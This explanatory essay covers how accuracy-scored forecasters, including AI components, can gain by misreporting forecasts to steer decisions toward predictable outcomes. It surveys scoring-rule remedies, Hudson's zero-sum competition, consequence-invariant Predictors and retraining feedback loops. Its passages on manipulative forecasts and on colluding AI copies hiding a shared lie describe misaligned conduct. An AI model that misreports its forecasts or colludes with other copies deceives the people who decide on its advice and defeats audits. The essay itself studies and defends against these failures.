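If Professor Procrastinate declines a review, nobody finds out whether he would have written it if he had accepted. A forecaster can give a separate forecast for every available action, but can directly score only the forecast for the chosen action, because nobody observes the outcomes of the others.

This matters mainly because the agent uses the forecasts to choose its action, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by steering the agent towards an action whose results are easy to predict. The forecaster may be an outside adviser, a department of the same hospital, or a component of an AI system in which another component makes the decisions.

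### How accuracy rewards can favour the worse action

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision-maker has two possible actions. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast chance of success, then pays the forecaster according to the negative Brier score, so that higher is better.

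If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action. A forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whether the action succeeds or fails, so the score is −0.25.

Suppose the forecaster instead gives the first action a 0.2 chance of success and reports the second honestly. The decision-maker now takes the second action, and the expected score is

−(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) ≈ −0.19

The forecaster gets a better score by lying, although the lie halves the chance of success. Checking the record won't reveal the lie, because the second action succeeds 25% of the time, as the forecaster said it would.

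The lie raises the forecaster's expected score because a correct forecast of p has an expected Brier score of −p(1 − p), which is worst when p is 0.5 and improves as p approaches 0 or 1. Even a perfectly informed forecaster therefore scores better when the decision-maker chooses actions with more predictable results.

The intensive-care unit has the same problem. If the forecaster honestly reports 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care, the unit gives extra care, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Hudson points out that the forecaster does best by reporting 90% for ordinary care and something above 90% for extra care. Extra care then looks useless, the unit doesn't give it, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Asking for a forecast for each action made a correct answer possible, as it had not been under the old 70% rule, but didn't give the forecaster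 a reason to report it.

A model that learns by small corrections towards past results doesn't necessarily search for such opportunities. Hudson describes several ways a model could still come to exploit them. It might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers might keep the best-scoring of many models. A model trained only on historical data might also behave this way once it can affect outcomes.

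### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Boeken and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. Their theorem concerns scoring rules that depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken. It assumes that the forecasts affect the outcome only through the action. It also assumes either that the forecasts completely determine the action, or that every action has some chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts are.

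The remaining condition is that a somewhat wrong forecast of an outcome that is easy to predict scores better than a correct forecast of one that is hard to predict. The Brier score meets this condition, since forecasting 0.4 when the true chance is 0.25 scores −0.21 on average, which is better than the −0.25 for a correct forecast of 0.5.

Under these conditions, no such rule can guarantee honest forecasts for every way the decision-maker might respond. The report with the best expected score for the forecaster may be wrong even for the action taken.

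Suppose the decision-maker takes the second action only if the forecast for the first is at most 0.4 and the forecast for the second is at least 0.4. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and 0.25, so the decision-maker takes the first action and the forecaster scores −0.25. A forecaster who reports 0.4 for both gets the second action and scores −0.21. Choosing at random some of the time doesn't by itself remove the incentive to misreport. If the decision-maker ignores the forecasts one time in three and tosses a coin, the honest forecaster scores about −0.24 and the dishonest one about −0.22.

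Few people would choose so perversely, and the theorem does not rule out a scoring rule that works for one particular way of choosing. But Othman and Sandholm had already proved an impossibility result for the most natural way, which is to always take the action that looks best. As Hudson states it, no "symmetric" scoring rule for a single forecaster can then guarantee both an honest forecast for the chosen action and the choice of the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be written without specifying which outcomes are good.

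### Paying the forecaster by results

One way around the result is to give up symmetry and reward the forecaster in proportion to the decision-maker's utility from the outcome, an approach Oesterheld and Conitzer studied in 2020. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the forecaster in the example expects 0.5 from the first action and 0.25 from the second, so it now prefers the better action too.

However, the forecaster has no reason to report accurate probabilities. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.25 lead to the same action as 0.5 and 0.25, so they earn the same payment. A hospital that paid this way would choose the right care but might plan its staffing around a badly wrong death rate.

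Boeken and colleagues correct this by adding a small reward for accuracy. Let utility and accuracy both run from 0 to 1, and suppose the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The payment is

utility + Δ × accuracy of the forecast for the action taken

Switching to a worse action lowers the forecaster's utility by more than Δ, and improved accuracy can raise it by at most Δ. The forecaster therefore leads the decision-maker to the best action and reports that action's chance of success honestly. It can still misstate the chances of the other actions, as long as it doesn't make them look better than the best one.

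The decision-maker has to know Δ without knowing which action is better. This requirement is reasonable for a risky operation that will turn out either much better or much worse than the alternative. For two drugs with nearly the same effect, Δ would have to be so small that the forecaster would hardly be paid for accuracy.

Hudson's more basic objection is that people often can't specify their utility function. Payment by results can also fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or can report. For example, a forecaster paid according to a patient's reported satisfaction would profit from a treatment that left the patient unable to complain. Payment by results gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, and symmetric rules were attractive because they seemed to avoid that.

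### Choosing at random and reweighting

The decision-maker can instead make sure that every forecast has some chance of being tested. In a method Chen and others proposed in 2011, the decision-maker gives every action a known, nonzero probability and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken.

Suppose the decision-maker takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. When it takes the unlikely action, the forecaster's score counts ten times. On average, the forecasts for both actions then count equally, however likely each action was, so the forecaster can't gain by changing the actions' probabilities and loses by misreporting either forecast.

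The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. If the intensive-care unit withheld extra care from a random 10% of these patients, about 7 more in every 100 would die. It could instead withhold extra care from one patient in 1,000, but the forecaster's score would then depend heavily on a few cases, each with a weight of 1,000, and a very large number of patients would be needed to average out the luck.

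Hudson adds that people often can't commit themselves to a sufficiently bad action, and may not know exactly how likely they were to take it. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method stays unbiased when the decision-maker has to estimate those probabilities from data. The decision-maker also has to follow through on the random choice, because backing out whenever an action looks dangerous leaves the forecasts about dangerous actions untested.

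### Scoring only the forecaster's error

Boeken and colleagues suggest another method, which starts from splitting the expected Brier loss in two. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the loss is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term, the divergence between the forecast and the true distribution, is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. In Othman and Sandholm's example, lying improves the forecaster's score because it reduces the second term. The decision-maker can remove that incentive by scoring the forecaster only on the first term.

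A single outcome doesn't reveal p, but repeated cases make it possible to estimate the divergence. If the decision-maker takes an action n times and a share s of the attempts succeed, the estimate for that action is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The last term corrects for chance variation in s. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, a forecast of 70% gets an estimated divergence of 0.0375, and a forecast of 50% gets −0.0025. The estimate can be negative in a particular sample, but its average across samples equals the true divergence for any n of at least 2.

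Unlike most methods, this one works even if forecasts affect outcomes directly, provided that some set of forecasts would be correct for the actions it leads to. But it needs several similar cases under the same forecasts, so it can't help with a one-off decision.

It also only partly solves the original problem. The forecaster who gives too low a forecast for the first action and reports 0.25 for the second has a divergence of zero, the same as an honest forecaster, because the forecast for the action taken is correct. Lying no longer improves the score, but it isn't penalized either, so a forecaster with any other reason to prefer the second action can still bring it about. Lying worsens the expected score only if the first action keeps some chance of being taken.

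### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution keeps the scoring rule symmetric and the choice deterministic, but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If the decision-maker takes an action that is easier to predict, everyone's accuracy score rises by the same amount, so nobody's reward increases.

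The decision-maker also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, it compares the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one.

Suppose both forecasters understate the first action, reporting 0.2 for it and 0.25 for the second. The decision-maker takes the second action and each forecaster scores zero. If either switched to an honest 0.5 for the first action, the decision-maker would take that action and the honest forecaster would beat its rival by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If one of them instead overstated the second action at 0.6, the decision-maker would take it and that forecaster would lose by (0.6 − 0.25)², or about 0.12. Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for every forecaster to be honest, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own report, and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium.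 Only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve that.

The table applies each method to the example and shows the forecaster's expected payment for an honest report and two false ones. Each report lists the forecast for the first action first.

| Payment rule | Honest (0.5, 0.25) | Understating (0.2, 0.25) | Overstating (0.9, 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| Utility | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
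| Utility + 0.2 × accuracy | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Reweighted Brier score | −0.44 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| Minus the divergence | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Zero-sum, against an honest rival | 0 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

Accuracy in the third row is 1 minus the squared error. Payments are comparable only within a row.

Hudson's main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The decision-maker must also stick to its rule when the forecasters disagree, which may be hard because the rule ignores the less favourable forecast for each action. Averaging the forecasts uses all the information, but Hudson's proof for averaging covers only two forecasters. With three or more, they may all understate how good the best action is by so much that no single forecaster can correct the average.

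Another version always takes an action on which the forecasters disagree. In theory, this makes honest forecasting strictly the best strategy for every action, whether or not it is taken, but tiny differences between forecasts would in practice leave the unit choosing its care more or less at random.

The forecasters might also collude. Collusion can't raise their total payment, and each could profit by betraying the others. But two copies of one AI system that treat their own choices as evidence of each other's may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and for the same reason they might not expect to gain by exposing a shared lie. A decision-maker would be safer with forecasters that differ from each other, though Hudson's theorem doesn't address this.

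Hudson tested the method by training models in a small artificial environment. Competition made their forecasts considerably more accurate and led to better choices. It also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than taking away the incentive to manipulate.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

All these methods reward a forecaster after its forecasts have influenced the world. Bengio and colleagues propose never rewarding, penalizing or selecting the Predictor in their Scientist AI system because of anything its released forecasts cause. They call training that meets this condition "consequence-invariant". The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and it is trained to match the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would reach from them.

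The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. But if it forecasts for the intensive-care unit, no stage of its training would favour it for causing more or fewer deaths, or for making deaths easier to predict. If the developers later learn what happened to the patients, they may add those results to the records for a new training run, but must not use them to correct the current run.

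The formal definition is based on swaps between possible futures. A permitted swap leaves the past unchanged and exchanges only futures that seemed equally likely before any data came in. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped version the same. The Bayesian answer always meets this condition, because evidence about the past gives no reason to favour one such future over the other.

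If a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast from 25% to 75% is self-fulfilling, a Predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a rise whenever it was below 10 and a fall whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because it must treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways. Any pull towards 10 when the number is positive must be matched by an equal pull towards −10 when it is negative. The Predictor can still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

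This describes a Predictor that has the symmetry perfectly, and a partly trained one will make lopsided errors. The paper therefore also argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To cause serious harm despite the Guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues expect such Predictors to be extremely rare among those with any given level of training error, and they see no reason for training to seek them out. Their theorem says

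P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error before training, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. To suggest why R might be small, the paper gives the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in a trained model are rarely independent, and one mistaken assumption about what harms people could produce all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only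 an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Searching for dangerous Predictors could show that R is too large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small. Consequence-invariance is also hard to verify from a system's answers. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors. Many releases that are each acceptable could together pose an unacceptable risk, so the designers have to check the whole sequence separately.

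Outside the training run, developers would also need to avoid selecting Predictors for the consequences of their forecasts. A company does this if it drops each Predictor whose forecasts displeased customers and builds on the others. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways models could come to manipulate outcomes.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper about the same project, suggested that the system could forecast a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. This would prevent it from deliberately swaying an election through its forecast of the result. But once people react to the forecast, the actual result no longer shows whether the forecast was right. Scoring it against that result would reintroduce the reward that the proposal was meant to remove.

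### Whether the whole system is still an agent

A predictor with no preferences about outcomes can't run an intensive-care unit by itself, because something has to compare its forecasts and choose an action. If a program uses the Predictor to forecast the result of each action and takes the action with the best predicted result, the program and the Predictor together pursue a goal, and it is natural to call the combination an agent.

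Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, and they say their guarantees don't cover the safety of agents built this way. They answer that the goal is then in the Scaffold, where people can audit it, and that people can also audit the choice between self-consistent forecasts.

That is an advantage because an auditor can look up the rule the system used to choose. But it leaves a problem that grows with the number of options. Suppose the program searches a million plans for one with a forecast risk below 1%. If the Predictor occasionally underestimates risk, the search will tend to find the plans whose risk it underestimates, even though the errors are accidental and the Predictor has no goal. A program choosing between two kinds of care is much less exposed to this problem than one that can invent its own plans.

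### Checking forecasts after the action

A warning that prompts a successful response looks false afterwards, as the warning about the patient with sepsis did. A government whose distancing rules kept Covid-19 cases low may conclude that its advisers were alarmist and ignore them next time.

The agent should compare each result with its forecast for the action that was taken. If 22 of 100 intensive-care patients die after extra care, that is good support for the 20% forecast. To check the 90% forecast, the unit needs patients who didn't get the extra care, which might happen during staff shortages. If 45 of 50 such patients die, that supports the forecast, but a shortage probably makes their other care worse too, so fewer might have died if they had missed only the extra care.

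A harmful forecast can pass the usual checks. Suppose a hospital treats two types of patient. Type A patients have a 30% risk of death with treatment and 60% without it, and type B patients have a 20% risk with treatment and 30% without. The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model trained on its records forecasts a 30% risk of death for type A and 20% for type B. The hospital then decides that treatment is wasted on high-risk patients and withdraws it from type A.

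Twice as many type A patients now die. The model still ranks the patients correctly, and the gap between the groups' death rates has grown from 10 percentage points to 40, so the model scores better than before on measures of how well it separates high-risk from low-risk patients. Its 30% forecast is now too low, but if the hospital retrains it on the new outcomes, it will forecast 60%, which will be accurate for as long as the hospital withholds treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warned that accurate models can do harm in this way. An auditor can detect the harm, which accuracy alone does not reveal, by comparing deaths in each group before and after the model's introduction.

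### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Retraining can make such errors permanent. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) discusses research by Adam and others on models that are later retrained on cases they made predictions about. If people rely too heavily on the predictions, the model's false-positive rate rises.

One of their examples is the choice between palliative care, which aims at comfort, and treatment that aims at a cure. Suppose treatment would save 1,000 patients, but a model wrongly predicts that 50 of them will die. Doctors trust the model and give those 50 palliative care, and all 50 die. The model was wrong about 5% of the curable patients, but its 50 errors are recorded as correct predictions. The record now contains 50 more deaths of curable patients, so a new model trained on it will be more likely to predict death for similar patients.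 This bias is the reverse of treatment drop-in, where later treatment makes patients look safer than they are.

Boeken and colleagues give conditions under which retraining does not damage the forecasts. The model must make a separate forecast for each action and be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. The forecasts must affect outcomes only through the action, and every action must have some chance of being taken, whatever the model forecasts. With enough data, one round of retraining then produces correct forecasts, and further rounds do not change them.

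In the palliative-care example, the 50 deaths would count only towards the forecast for palliative care, and the forecast for treatment would stay correct. The hospital would have to record which care each patient received and anything the doctors knew that influenced both the choice of care and the outcome. It would also have to keep treating some patients the model predicts will die.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

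Often nobody knows whether a prediction affects its outcome. If a bank refuses a loan because it predicts insolvency, and the applicant then goes bankrupt, the refusal may have caused the bankruptcy, or the applicant may have gone bankrupt anyway. The bank can't tell which by comparing past predictions with outcomes, because the applicants it expected to fail were already in worse financial condition than the others.

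Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test to run before anyone trains or deploys a model. For each case, the researcher tosses a coin to choose which of two predictions to issue, lets people respond as they normally would, and records the outcome. If the difference between the two groups' outcomes is statistically significant, the predictions affect the outcome.

They also calculate how many cases the test needs. Let a be the chance of the outcome after one prediction and b the chance after the other. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group is about

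N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If the chances are 50% and 40%, N is about 190. If they are 50% and 49%, it is about 19,200.

The formula gives the number of cases at which a difference of exactly the expected size would just reach significance. By chance, the observed difference will be smaller than expected about half the time, so a test with this many cases misses about half of real effects. An 80% chance of detection, the usual standard, requires roughly twice as many cases.

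Gower-Winter and Krempl simulated many pairs of probabilities with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases per group, running each combination 25 times. As expected, 10 cases per group were enough to detect very large effects of the predictions, but even 10,000 were too few to detect an effect close to zero. They call the combinations where the effect can't be detected "regions of indistinguishability". By their formula, for probabilities near 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 44 percentage points with 10 cases per group, 14 with 100, 4.4 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 10,000.

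In these simulations the outcome depended only on the prediction, which Gower-Winter and Krempl admit is unrealistic. They also simulate more complicated effects in existing datasets on subjects such as breast cancer, diabetes and loans, and conclude that the test can succeed in many settings.

The simple version assumes that predictions affect everyone the same way. If a warning makes half the patients take better care of themselves and the other half give up, the effects may cancel out and the test will miss them. Making random predictions can also be unethical, for example when it means telling doctors that a curable patient is going to die. The test is better suited to cases where a false prediction does little harm, such as film recommendation, than to intensive care.

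An agent that acts on its own forecasts knows that they change outcomes, but it may not know whether they do so other than through its action. If they do, its action-conditional forecasts could be wrong. The intensive-care unit could adapt the test to check for this. It would give every patient of a certain type extra care, decide at random whether the nurses see the forecast, and compare the death rates. The unit would not have to issue false predictions or withhold the extra care from any of these patients.

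### A checklist for auditors

1. Get the forecasts as they stood before the decision, with the action each one assumed and what it counted as doing nothing.
2. Compare each outcome with the forecast for the action actually taken. Keep policy forecasts separate and check them against all the cases they covered.
3. For every action not taken, ask what else supports its forecast, such as a randomised trial, a staff shortage or another hospital's records. If nothing does, call the forecast untested.
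4. Find out what the forecaster gains from a good score, and whether a false forecast for a rejected action could have improved it.
5. Count the outcomes that matter, such as deaths, for each group before and after the forecasts came into use.
6. Check whether the model has been retrained on cases it influenced, and whether the records show the forecast, the action and the reasons for the action in each case.
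7. If a test found that forecasts don't affect outcomes, work out the smallest effect it could have detected.
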